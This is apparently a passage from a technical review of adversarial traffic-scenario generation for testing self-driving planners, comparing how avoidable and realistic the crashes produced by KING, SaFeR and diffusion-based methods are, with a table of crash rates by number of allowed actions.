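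*OnCue* tests avoidability without relying on one planner. Like the escape solver of Seyam and colleagues, it keeps the adversary's path fixed and searches for a safe ego manoeuvre, trying up to 1,316. KING produced an avoidable hidden encounter in 1,504 requests (57.3%). Nearly all the rest failed because the adversary never touched the reference path or did not stay hidden long enough. The search failed to find an escape in only two cases, but it had access to the future traffic and sometimes treated the adversary as visible to the ego vehicle earlier than it really was. By this test, KING's collisions were mostly avoidable, although its speeds, accelerations and turning rates were far from those of recorded cars.

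### When the prior excludes the test

A defender of KING can answer that the search is meant to find unusual behaviour. Drivers rarely stop between two lanes, but a planner should still brake when one does, and AIM-BEV did not. Li, Ye and colleagues, who build on a learned prior, acknowledge that such models tend to generate common motion and do not easily generate rare, dangerous encounters.

SaFeR provides a direct measurement of this cost. Cui and colleagues varied how many of the most likely actions the adversary could choose from:

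| Actions allowed | Crash rate | Solved by the planner | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.796 |

Reducing the number of actions to choose from from 20 to 10 eliminated almost three quarters of the crashes but made the accelerations only slightly more typical. With 100 actions, the accelerations were much less typical, yet the planner still handled 80.1% of the scenes. Unusual behaviour can therefore still give the ego vehicle a fair chance to respond.

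Removing the prior can also make traffic unrealistic. Beyond 20 actions, SaFeR found few additional crashes, and most of the extra freedom produced strange driving. The problem can be worse for diffusion models, because the network has not learned to complete scenes far from its training data. When Li, Ye and colleagues removed the limit on how far guidance could move each estimate, the share of valid scenes in ordinary generation fell from 72.3% to 18.2%.

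A tester could combine the approaches by letting KING search without a prior, discarding the crashes that the ego vehicle could not avoid, and using a learned model to estimate how rare the rest are. These estimates would help the tester decide which failures to fix first, while the search could still find unusual ones. The estimates would be least reliable for the rarest behaviour, because the model's training recordings contain few examples of it.
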